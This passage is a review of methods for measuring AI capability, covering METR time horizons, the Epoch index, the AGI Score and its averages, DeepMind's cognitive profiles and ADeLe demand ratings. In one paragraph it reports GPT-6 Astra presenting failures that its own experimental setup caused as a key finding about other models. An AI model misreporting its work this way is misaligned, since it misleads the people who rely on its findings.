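Each AI system then makes several attempts at each task. METR's original method fits this line to each system's results:

log odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time)

The fit gives less weight to large families of similar tasks, and ignores how long the AI system takes. At 50% success the log odds are 0, so the horizon is 2^(a/b). For a system with a = 4.2 and b = 0.7, and time in minutes, the formula gives:

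| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 80% |
| 32 minutes | 67% |
| 64 minutes | 50% |
| 128 minutes | 33% |
| 256 minutes | 20% |

This system has a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Saying it "can do one-hour tasks" omits that it fails about half of them.

GPT-4 has a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Kwa and colleagues estimated o3's at about 110 minutes. They found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. They calculated that if the trend continued and held for real software work, within five years AI systems would be able to automate many tasks that take people a month.

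METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If we ignore changes in the task set, the best estimates for o3 and Opus 4.6 imply a doubling every 3.6 months, but the lower end of the Opus 4.6 interval implies one every 6.3 months, close to the original trend. The interval is wide because METR's set has few tasks long enough for such a model to fail, and the human completion times for long tasks are more often guesses. METR's plot ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos, so it doesn't include the models that now lead the index.

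The estimates held up fairly well when METR changed its tasks and testing software in January 2026. METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models, and the new values generally fell within the earlier intervals. For models near the top of the range, though, the intervals were so wide that they would contain almost any new estimate.

### What human time leaves out

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the results of 26 AI systems. They replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve shared by all the systems. In their fuller model, difficulty also varies by task family and by individual task. The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier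 than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their models also predicted held-out results better than the straight line did.

Time has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one model's horizon is twice another's. But this ratio compares task lengths, and the flat stretch shows that equal multiples of task length do not reflect equal gains in ability.

Human time also misses some sources of difficulty. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that some simple problems in spatial reasoning or intuitive physics take people very little time but are hard for AI, while AI can quickly do other tasks that would take people extremely long. METR's tasks can also all be scored automatically, which is where reinforcement learning works best, so a 12-hour horizon in software engineering may not carry over to work that needs a human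 judge. The same article still considers the measure useful because time is a common unit for very different tasks, and it takes the clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real. Nguyen and Fithian likewise found that, across the whole range, human time is a good guide to how hard a task is for AI.

### One number and real work

Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering show how much a model's ability in one field can differ from its overall score. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Epoch AI scales the separate indices to match the general one, so a mathematics score of 170 means that the model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with an overall score of 170.

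The prediction errors in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fit the "Claudiness" pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

A more demanding check is whether the index predicts success outside benchmarks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks from the regular work of Epoch AI's staff, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards for human employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, and Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of the work if a person had submitted it.

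In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Hong and colleagues also warn that 65% may reflect success on the easier criteria, so it does not mean AI is 65% of the way to automation. They had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

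*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a further round in November, in which none of six models met the standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in this round and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

How badly the index failed here depends on the slope of the work test, which nobody appears to have estimated. Going from 65% to 82% multiplies the odds by about 2.5. If the test were as steep as FrontierMath seemed to be between the two small GPT-5 models, a three-point lead on the index would produce this gap, and the index is uncertain by about that much for leading models. If it were only as steep as WinoGrande, the gap would require a 21-point lead, far too large to reconcile with a tie.

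The small number of tasks adds to the uncertainty, since completely failing one of the 11 lowers a model's score by 9 points. So the result does not prove that Fable 5.2 has more general capability than GPT-6.2 Astra. But the tie on the index would have been a poor guide for an employer choosing between them for work like Epoch AI's.

### Trends and forecasts

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that a single number cannot fully describe a model, but uses one because it is the simplest assumption that might work. The fitted statistical model accounted for an average of 71% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40.

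The common scale also makes long-term comparisons possible. GPT-2 and many later, much better models would all score zero on FrontierMath, while nearly all recent models would get close to full marks on WinoGrande. Linking overlapping benchmarks makes it possible to measure progress from GPT-2 to recent models, which no single benchmark can do.

In late 2025, the paper estimated that the leading models were gaining 0.55 units a year, or about 13 index points, and projected that they would reach 4.4 units by October 2028. Extending that trend gives roughly 167 on the public index for November 2026. Fable 5.2 scored 174, about half a year ahead of the projection, which is a fairly small error for a straight-line forecast made a year earlier.

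Converting index values into time horizons makes them easier to interpret. The paper fitted a conversion on about 60% of the models that had both measures and tested it on the rest:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

The conversion explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because both measures rise with release date. Under the formula, a five-point rise in the index slightly more than doubles the horizon, which matches Epoch AI's rule of thumb. That rule would put Fable 5.2's horizon at about 28 times GPT-5's, but METR's plot has no estimate for Fable 5.2.

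Long-range conversions are much less reliable. The paper converts its 2028 forecast to a horizon of 17 weeks, but its formula gives about 1,900 hours for 4.4 units, or 48 weeks of 40 hours. Because the formula is exponential, an error of 0.1 units changes the horizon by about 45%.

The paper also uses the scale to estimate how quickly AI developers are reducing the computation needed to reach a given capability. Within a family of models trained in the same way, capability rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training computation, by about 0.168 units each time computation grows by a factor of 2.72. Better methods added about 0.297 units a year at the frontier. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives a factor of about 6, so each year developers needed about a sixth as much computation as the year before to reach the same capability. The estimate is based on three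 families of Llama models, and across them the plausible range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50.

A common scale might also reveal a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In simulations where the rate of progress doubled, the paper's method usually detected the change within two or three months. But when the simulated rate stayed constant, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, so the paper recommends it only as a prompt for further investigation. In the real data, the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in spring 2024, just short of the doubling the method counts as an acceleration.

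That finding depends on the convention of treating equal steps on the scale as equal gains. Time horizons give it some independent support, because Kwa and colleagues found signs that the doubling time had shortened from seven months to four in 2024. Part of that speed-up may have occurred because the leading models were then in the range of task lengths where Nguyen and Fithian found that horizons were easier to lengthen. This cannot explain the fast growth from o3 to Opus 4.6, because both models already had horizons well beyond 30 minutes.

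## Human cognitive abilities as the yardstick

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people to do, but most of its tasks come from software engineering. Other researchers use people as the standard for the whole range of mental abilities. They start with a list of abilities from psychology and check how much of the list an AI system covers. Bringsjord and Schimanski proposed an early version, Psychometric AI, in 2003. As Besold and colleagues describe it, an agent counts as intelligent if and only if it does well on every established, validated test of intelligence and mental ability.

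Two recent frameworks measure current models against human cognitive abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds up scores in ten domains, while Google DeepMind proposes a profile of ten faculties with no total score. Both groups decide in advance what "general" should cover, whereas the coverage of a capability index depends on which benchmarks others have built.

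### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll taxonomy

Hendrycks and colleagues take their list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll taxonomy, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The taxonomy summarises more than a century of factor analysis of human test scores and has three levels. The general factor, g, is at the top, and below it are broad abilities such as short-term memory, processing speed and fluid reasoning (reasoning about unfamiliar problems). The bottom level has more than 80 narrow abilities, such as induction and spatial scanning. Almost all major IQ tests that psychologists give one-to-one now follow the taxonomy, explicitly or implicitly.

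*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes how a list of human cognitive abilities became a test for machines. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who worked on *A Definition of AGI*, had listed 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and formed ten domains from the rest.

Factor analysis detects only differences between people, so the taxonomy is a good description of how people differ, but it may omit abilities that everyone has and a machine lacks.

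### The AGI Score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". Each of their ten domains contributes up to 10 points to a total of 100, the AGI Score. They graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
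| Reading and writing | Find the missing letter in "do_r" | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
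| Visual processing | Find the shape that matches a rotated one | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain's points are split among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4 points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what others know or believe) are worth 2 each, and planning and adaptation are worth 1 each. GPT-5 got half the points for induction, none for adaptation and full marks for the rest.

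Hendrycks and colleagues define the AGI Score through task descriptions with examples rather than a fixed set of questions. Testers grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. Passing a particular dataset is usually necessary but not sufficient to pass a task. If developers may have trained on similar questions, testers should rephrase them or use different ones. These rules make the definition harder to game and slower to go out of date than a benchmark, but they also allow two testers to reach different totals for the same model. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to judge whether a grader was reasonable.

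The grades are coarse. Both models got 0 out of 4 for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. One example question is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, which never took place. A more finely graded test might have found a difference between them, but these scores show only that both models hallucinated too often to earn a point.

It is also unclear who would score 100. Hendrycks and colleagues say the full score represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the tested areas, and that having a college degree is not enough. The example questions include ones on the Congress of Vienna, the shape of the sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, and spotting the wrong note in a tune, and many well-educated adults would miss some of them. A deaf adult could lose the 10 points for auditory processing and 2 more for auditory working memory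 without being less generally intelligent. The score compares a system with a standard written by the test's designers, so GPT-5's 57% does not mean it had 57% of a typical graduate's ability.

The zero for long-term memory storage is the most striking result. The tasks ask a system to remember a conversation from yesterday, a film from last weekend or a user's standing preferences. Hendrycks and colleagues write that without such memory a model has a kind of "amnesia" and must relearn the context in every interaction. Developers work around this by giving a model very long inputs or letting it search stored documents, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions" that hide a weakness without removing it. But a system that saved notes and reread them could pass many of the memory tasks as described, so a tester who failed it would be judging how it remembers as well as whether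 it does.

Scores for newer models are hard to find. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used the 2025 scores that November. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compared GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests, noted that nobody had directly evaluated the model on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence. GPT-5's profile probably understates what newer models can do, at least in adaptation, because they have scored close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, whose games also require players to infer unstated rules from feedback.

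### Adding, multiplying and everything between

GPT-5's ten domain scores are 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3. They add up to 57 out of 100, a total in which excellent mathematics can make up for having no lasting memory. The *geometric mean*, which is the tenth root of the scores' product, is 0 because one score is 0, however high the others are.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, and warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be severely limited by a zero for memory storage. They therefore recommend reporting the ten scores along with the total.

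Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different total that penalises uneven scores. It uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, p:

average = (mean of score^p)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores more severely still. Fourati computes the average for all values of p from −1 to 1 and takes the mean of the results as the coherence score. His results, in percent, are:

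| | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

His ordinary average for GPT-5 is one point above the published total. The geometric mean is 16 rather than 0 because he replaces every zero with a tiny positive number, which he describes as a minimal detectable competence. With the published domain scores, the coherence score is 23% if that number is one millionth of full marks and 36% if it is 1%. Hendrycks and colleagues award whole points, so the lowest score above zero in any domain is 10%, and a reported zero could be a true zero or 1%.

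The coherence score also depends heavily on the weakest domain. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that improves only in memory storage, from 0 to 30%. Its AGI Score would rise from 57 to 60, and its coherence score from 23% to about 54%. He considers such jumps a strength because they reward developers for removing bottlenecks. That is reasonable if memory storage limits everything else a system does, but GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics with a zero for memory storage.

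Strict averages also depend on how one divides the mind into abilities. McGrew's list of 16 abilities treats long-term storage and retrieval as one. If the AGI Score did the same and averaged GPT-5's scores of 0 for storage and 4 for retrieval, the same answers would raise its ordinary average from 57% to 61% and its geometric mean from 0 to 54%.

Finer divisions have the opposite effect. Fourati applies geometric means within the domains and finds that GPT-5's 60% for auditory processing falls almost to zero, because the model scored zero on phonetic coding, rhythm and musical judgement. He concludes that the published domain scores are inflated. But a person with no sense of rhythm and full marks for everything else would score only 6% for auditory processing under the unweighted version of this calculation.

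As further support, Fourati points out that versions of GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to the model's coherence score of 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because the ARC and coherence percentages have different meanings. A harder or easier set of puzzles would have changed the ARC score without affecting the coherence score.

The ordinary average has a milder version of the same dependence. General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics make up 30% of the AGI Score, and all three suit a system trained on text. Counting them as a single domain would lower GPT-5's total to 47%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to prioritize breadth, and say that other weights could be reasonable. Neither kind of average shows how much memory is worth relative to mathematics, so a reader who has the ten domain scores loses little by ignoring the total.

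### DeepMind's profiles

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, gives no total score. Shane Legg, who had defined universal intelligence with Hutter, is a co-author. The paper lists ten cognitive faculties, drawing on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

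The lists differ in ways that affect the results. Three of the ten domains in the AGI Score cover memory, following the human division into working memory, long-term storage, and retrieval. DeepMind's framework has a single memory faculty and measures only how well a system keeps track of information, because the mechanisms of human memory may not be relevant to machines. Speed makes up a tenth of the AGI Score, but DeepMind's framework measures it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

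The proposed evaluation has three stages. Testers first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, in several formats and at several levels of difficulty. They keep the tasks secret so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party checks both the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, testers report what percentage of these people the system outperforms in each faculty.

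These percentages have a clearer meaning than points on the AGI Score because they compare a system with people who took the tests. They also don't change when someone adds another AI system. But percentiles are ordinal, and a system that beats everyone in the sample can improve without its percentile changing.

Burnell and colleagues describe a system below the human median on one or more faculties as having "significant cognitive weaknesses". Most people would fit this description. If scores on the ten faculties were normally distributed and every pair correlated at 0.5, only one person in 11 would be above the median on all ten. That correlation is roughly the upper end of what psychologists find between human ability tests. A system that scored above the median on all ten would have a more even profile than most of the people it is compared with, so the standard is harder to meet than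 "as good as a typical adult" suggests.

The framework also requires aggregation, since testers have to combine results from many tasks into one score per faculty. Burnell and colleagues suggest using either a simple average or an item response model, and ask for a margin of uncertainty around each estimate.

They also want testers to evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and users never interact with the model alone. They acknowledge that if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures searching rather than memory. Giving the human participants the same tools makes the comparison fairer, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

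The three profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues judged existing benchmarks insufficient for profiling real ones, with large gaps in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest to fill these gaps, hosted on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April to design evaluations for those four faculties or for executive functions, and could test them on leading models. The prizes totalled $200,000, and DeepMind planned to announce the winners on 1 June. A contest like this can supply tasks for the first stage, but the human baselines need a separate and probably more expensive effort.

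### Levels that experts assign

In June 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published its AI Capability Indicators, which cover nine areas, including language, problem solving, creativity and vision. They also cover physical manipulation, which the AGI Score does not. Each area has a five-level scale, with the top level close to full human ability. Experts review the available evidence and decide which level describes current AI. Their first ratings, based on systems from late 2024, were all level 2 or 3.

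Expert judgement can draw on evidence that no single test battery covers, such as how robots perform outside the laboratory, and policymakers can understand the level descriptions without knowing statistics. But five levels are too few to register most year-to-year progress, and the steps between them are not necessarily equal. The ratings also describe the state of the technology rather than any one system, so they can't show whether a single model combines the best language ability with the best problem solving.

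### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

All these frameworks assume that human abilities are the right categories for describing a machine. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. They argue that a language model can get a score on an intelligence or personality test without having the trait that the test measures in people. Test designers select and calibrate their questions on a particular human population, which does not include machines.

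Measurement invariance fails if the loadings, which describe how strongly each answer depends on the trait, differ between people and machines. Equal scores can then reflect different levels of the trait. If every loading is zero for machines, their scores contain no information about the trait.

Similar averages don't show that the loadings match. Personality questionnaires usually include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", which people rate from 1 to 5. A model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on the first and, after the scoring is reversed, 2 on the second. Its average is 3, about the same as an ordinary person's, even though its answers don't depend on what the statements say.

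Contreras summarises work by Dorner and others, who gave a standard personality test to three language models in 2023. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, which shifted their answers by up to 1.5 points. The five personality factors found in people did not appear in the models' answers, even where those answers scored well on the usual measure of internal consistency. Other researchers found that translating a question changed models' scores by 5% to 20%. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise concludes that one should not assume that tests of sexism, racism and morality validated on people are valid for language models.

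This evidence concerns personality and attitudes, where a model describes itself or gives an opinion. An ability test has correct answers, and agreeing with everything does not earn marks, so the findings do not transfer directly to the AGI Score. The most relevant evidence on abilities is that Ilić and Gignac could not fit four of the taxonomy's broad abilities to language models' scores. But a model could have all the human abilities even if the differences between models followed another pattern.

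The AGI Score's results show that a language model can lack a basic ability and still do well at more complex tasks. GPT-4 got no points for recognising letters, but 2 out of 3 for reading comprehension and 3 out of 3 for writing. In people, weakness in a basic ability is a good reason to expect trouble with whatever builds on it. A person who could not find the missing letter in "do_r" would be unlikely to write a well-organised paragraph. Language models can learn to write without learning to spell because they process text in chunks that often span several letters.

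Tests of working memory raise a similar doubt. A person who hears four nonsense words and repeats them in alphabetical order has to hold them in mind, while a language model doing the task in text still has the words in its input. GPT-4 and GPT-5 got full marks for textual working memory, but this may reflect the ability to sort a visible list more than the ability to hold information in mind.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why more questions of the same kind can't settle which ability a test measures. Success on a set of legal questions fits the description "general legal reasoning", but it also fits "answering questions about a supplied text". Both descriptions predict success on every question in the test, but only the first predicts success on a task that requires finding the relevant law. Testers therefore have to vary whether the law is supplied.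 Similarly, in a working memory test that uses a word list, they could remove the list from the model's input before asking for the answer.

Hendrycks and colleagues justify human tests on the grounds that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. If AGI means matching a well-educated adult, what adults can do is relevant by definition. Besold and colleagues had already argued that even someone who wants to measure human-level intelligence can't assume that human tests work on other kinds of subjects. An intelligent machine may fail because of how testers present the questions. Researchers avoid this problem with animals by using rewards rather than instructions. A machine may also pass without being intelligent, as the short program that took IQ tests did.

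Burnell and colleagues make a more modest claim, since their framework concerns what a system can accomplish, not how it does it. They expect some human faculties to prove irrelevant to machines, and machines to have others that people lack, such as reading text directly without seeing it. They ask that a system understand such text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page.

The objection is more damaging to some conclusions from the scores than to others. A tester can report that GPT-5 could not remember yesterday's conversation without any theory of human memory, and the finding matters to anyone who wants an assistant that remembers. Read this way, the AGI Score is a broad checklist of performance. But Hendrycks and colleagues set out to learn whether AI systems "possess the underlying CHC narrow abilities that humans have". Claiming that they do requires evidence that scores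 on the tasks correlate in machines as they do in people, or at least that each score predicts success on new tasks that should need the same ability. Olawale Salaudeen worked on both *A Definition of AGI* and the paper by Sühr and colleagues, and the two are compatible if one reads the score as a checklist.

Sühr and colleagues prefer tests designed for AI from the start, measuring traits that may have no human counterpart. Such tests could describe machines better, but they would not show whether a machine matches a person unless people could take them too. An easier first step would be to check whether scores on human abilities predict how machines perform on other tasks. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long, many-step tasks, and one with weak social cognition to do poorly where several people interact. They say researchers still need to establish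 these links. If two systems differed only in their planning scores and did equally well on long projects, the planning tests would be measuring something other than planning.

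## Rating what each item demands

To check whether planning scores predict success on long projects, a tester has to know how much planning each project requires, but benchmarks rarely include this information. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) rates how much of each of 18 abilities every item demands, then uses the ratings to estimate how much of each ability a model has. The paper calls its collection of rated items ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". The method applies the distinction between performance and ability made by Hernández-Orallo, a co-author.

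### Eighteen rubrics

Each demand has a rubric with a general description, levels from 0 (the item requires none of it) to 5+, and three example items per level. Zhou and colleagues call eleven of the demands elemental abilities. These include attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and modelling other minds. Another five are kinds of knowledge: everyday knowledge and the applied, formal, natural and social sciences.

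The other two, atypicality and volume, make an item harder without requiring more of any particular ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared elsewhere, for instance in training data. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to complete the item. For example, an item with ten easy additions, all of which must be right, requires no more arithmetic skill than a single addition but leaves more room for error. A nineteenth rating, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess would fail, which is 75 for a question with four options.

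In a well-known test from developmental psychology, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. The test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. This item might be rated level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The list of abilities draws on research on people, animals and AI. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues wrote that some concepts from human psychology, such as working memory and processing speed, are not very insightful for AI systems. They treat two abilities as distinct if many conceivable tasks require a lot of one and little of the other, even if every person or model tested so far has similar levels of both. The list therefore doesn't depend on which people or models are tested, unlike the results of factor analysis.

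### A language model as rater

The items come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. After removing those with doubtful answers and those that automatic graders could not mark reliably, Zhou and colleagues had 16,108 items. They used the language model GPT-4o to produce the 289,944 ratings these items required.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the co-authors rated a sample of 50 items for each demand, with three people per item. Where their ratings differed by two levels or more, they discussed the item until they agreed. The measure of agreement compares the spread of the ratings with the spread expected from random ratings, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement averaged 0.83 among the human raters before discussion, and 0.86 between GPT-4o and their final ratings.

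On a six-level scale, 0.86 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.9 levels, which is accurate enough to tell easy items from hard ones. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of items, but a consistent bias would not. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues report no case where GPT-4o rated an item at least two levels below the human consensus, but several where it rated one at least two levels above. For a question about the results of fertilisation, the human raters chose level 0 for applied science and GPT-4o chose level 4.

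GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested, and its successes and failures were the easiest to predict. It was still the most predictable model when Zhou and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 as the rater instead, which is evidence against the explanation that GPT-4o simply gives high ratings to whatever it finds hard itself. Predictions were about as accurate overall with DeepSeek-V3, and somewhat worse with a much smaller rater, Llama 3.1 8B. The method therefore doesn't depend on one particular rater, although different language models may share the same biases.

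### How a model gets its score

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. To get this number, Zhou and colleagues ran the model on all the items, then kept only the 3,785 where natural science was the dominant demand, meaning that no other demand had a higher level. An item with level 4 for natural science and level 5 for logic, for example, would drop out because a model may fail it on the logic.

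Next they calculated the model's success rate at each level and fitted the item response curve to these rates, with the demand level as the difficulty and an adjustable slope. Levels with at least 100 items have equal weight in the fit, and levels with fewer items count for less. Llama's curve crosses 50% at 4.3, so its ability is 4.3. It should solve about half of the items at that level, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5.

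Llama solved 62% of the 3,785 items, of which 699 were at level 5. If someone made the test harder by including each level 5 item 500 times, level 5 would make up 99% of the test, and Llama's accuracy would fall below 40%. But its success rate at each level would not change, so the curve and the ability of 4.3 would stay the same. The ability also stays the same when testers add other models, which can shift every score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

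Repeating the same items is an easy case, however. New level 5 items could change the success rate at that level. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* compares two questions, one rated 5 for reasoning and at most 2 on every other dimension, and one rated 5 on every dimension. The second is surely harder, but both count the same towards a model's reasoning ability. A collection with more questions of the second kind would give the same model a lower reasoning score.

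Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on how the demands correlate in the collection. The profiles stayed similar when they removed nearly 10,000 items, but they had chosen items whose ratings were almost the same as those of items they kept. So although an ADeLe score doesn't depend on other models, it still depends partly on the choice of items.

A model can also fail a question because of a demand other than the dominant one. In another of the lab's examples, a model with an ability of 6 in formal science and 1 in natural science gets a question that demands level 4 in formal science and level 3 in natural science. It fails because it doesn't know enough natural science, but the failure lowers its formal science score and leaves its natural science score unchanged.

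Zhou and colleagues define a model's ability as the area under its curve from level 0 upwards. This area equals the 50% point, the level where the model succeeds half the time, if the model solves nearly everything at level 0. For a weaker model whose curve starts at 62% at level 0 and crosses 50% at level 1, the area is about 1.9, nearly twice the 50% point. Ability can therefore be reliably read as the 50% point only for models that handle the easiest items well.

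### What the benchmarks required

The ratings also make it possible to check whether a benchmark measures what its designers intended. Zhou and colleagues call a benchmark *sensitive* to an ability if its items average at least level 2 on that demand and have a standard deviation of at least 1. They call it *specific* if all the demands it is not meant to measure average below 2. None of the 20 benchmarks met both standards. Some examples:

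| Benchmark | Intended to measure | Sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation, extracting patient details | Attention |
| TimeQA | Reasoning about time | Everyday knowledge |
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Applied and social science |
| SAT | Critical thinking, problem solving | Atypicality |
| OmniMath | Olympiad mathematics | Logic, abstraction, attention, identifying relevant information |

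The result for MedCalcBench is useful to a hospital, because a model that knows the formula could still fail there by overlooking a detail in a long patient record. But "not sensitive" can be misleading. OmniMath fails the sensitivity test for knowledge of formal science, which includes mathematics, even though its items require a lot of this knowledge. The reason must be that they all require a similar amount. If every item is at level 4, a test can still distinguish well between models with abilities near 4, but not between weaker ones. The thresholds of 2 and 1 are also conventions.

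Ratings can help explain contradictory claims about whether language models can reason. One of the 15 models, a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen that learned from the answers of DeepSeek-R1, has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative, 4.3 in logical and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. Its scores on four benchmarks that supposedly test reasoning range from excellent to poor:

| Benchmark | Content | Score |
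|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 90.5% |
| OlymMATH Easy | Olympiad mathematics | 61.8% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 59.1% |
| OlymMATH Hard | Harder olympiad mathematics | 13.3% |

A typical GSM8K item has levels of 2, 1 and 0 for the three kinds of reasoning, far below the model's abilities. GPQA requires less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy but much more scientific knowledge, which explains why the model did slightly worse on it. Someone who looked at only one benchmark might conclude that the model reasons very well, if it was GSM8K, or that it can't reason, if it was OlymMATH Hard.

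The last score is a problem for the method, though, because the profile correctly predicts which benchmark is hardest but not how badly the model does on it. Reasoning demands in OlymMATH Hard are mostly at level 4, with a few at level 5. A model with abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 should solve more than half of the level 4 items, but this one solved 13.3% of the whole set. Other demands, such as mathematical knowledge and volume, may explain the gap. Or level 4 may be so broad that it includes both ordinary olympiad problems and much harder ones.

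In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues apply the ratings to RIMO, a set of olympiad problems with two versions, one asking for numerical answers and the other for proofs. Models did worse on the proofs, and RIMO's designers attributed this to weak mathematical reasoning. According to the ratings, the two versions require similar levels of reasoning, but the proofs require much more verbal expression and more monitoring of one's own thinking. The two versions are also graded differently, so the lower scores on proofs are poor evidence of weak reasoning.

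### Size and reasoning

Six of the 15 models were from OpenAI, including the small Babbage-002 and the reasoning model o1. The others were five versions of Llama 3 and four sizes of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Overall accuracy ranged from 10% for Babbage-002 to 84% for o1.

Zhou and colleagues found that a model's knowledge depended mostly on its size. Models trained to reason at length before answering were better at logical and quantitative reasoning. They were also better at identifying relevant information and modelling other minds, even with only 7 billion parameters. This finding is more informative than a single general score because it indicates that training a small model to reason doesn't make up for missing knowledge.

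They also report diminishing returns to size, since nearly all abilities improved little between the second-largest and largest models in both the Llama and Qwen series. The evidence for this is thinner. The two largest Qwen models have 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the last step only slightly more than doubled the size, while the first step, from 1.5 to 7 billion, increased it nearly fivefold. The largest Llama model comes from an earlier release than the others.

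### Predicting success on single items

If the ratings capture what makes items difficult, they should predict which items a model will solve. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest on the 19 ratings of each item and the model's record of successes and failures. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees.

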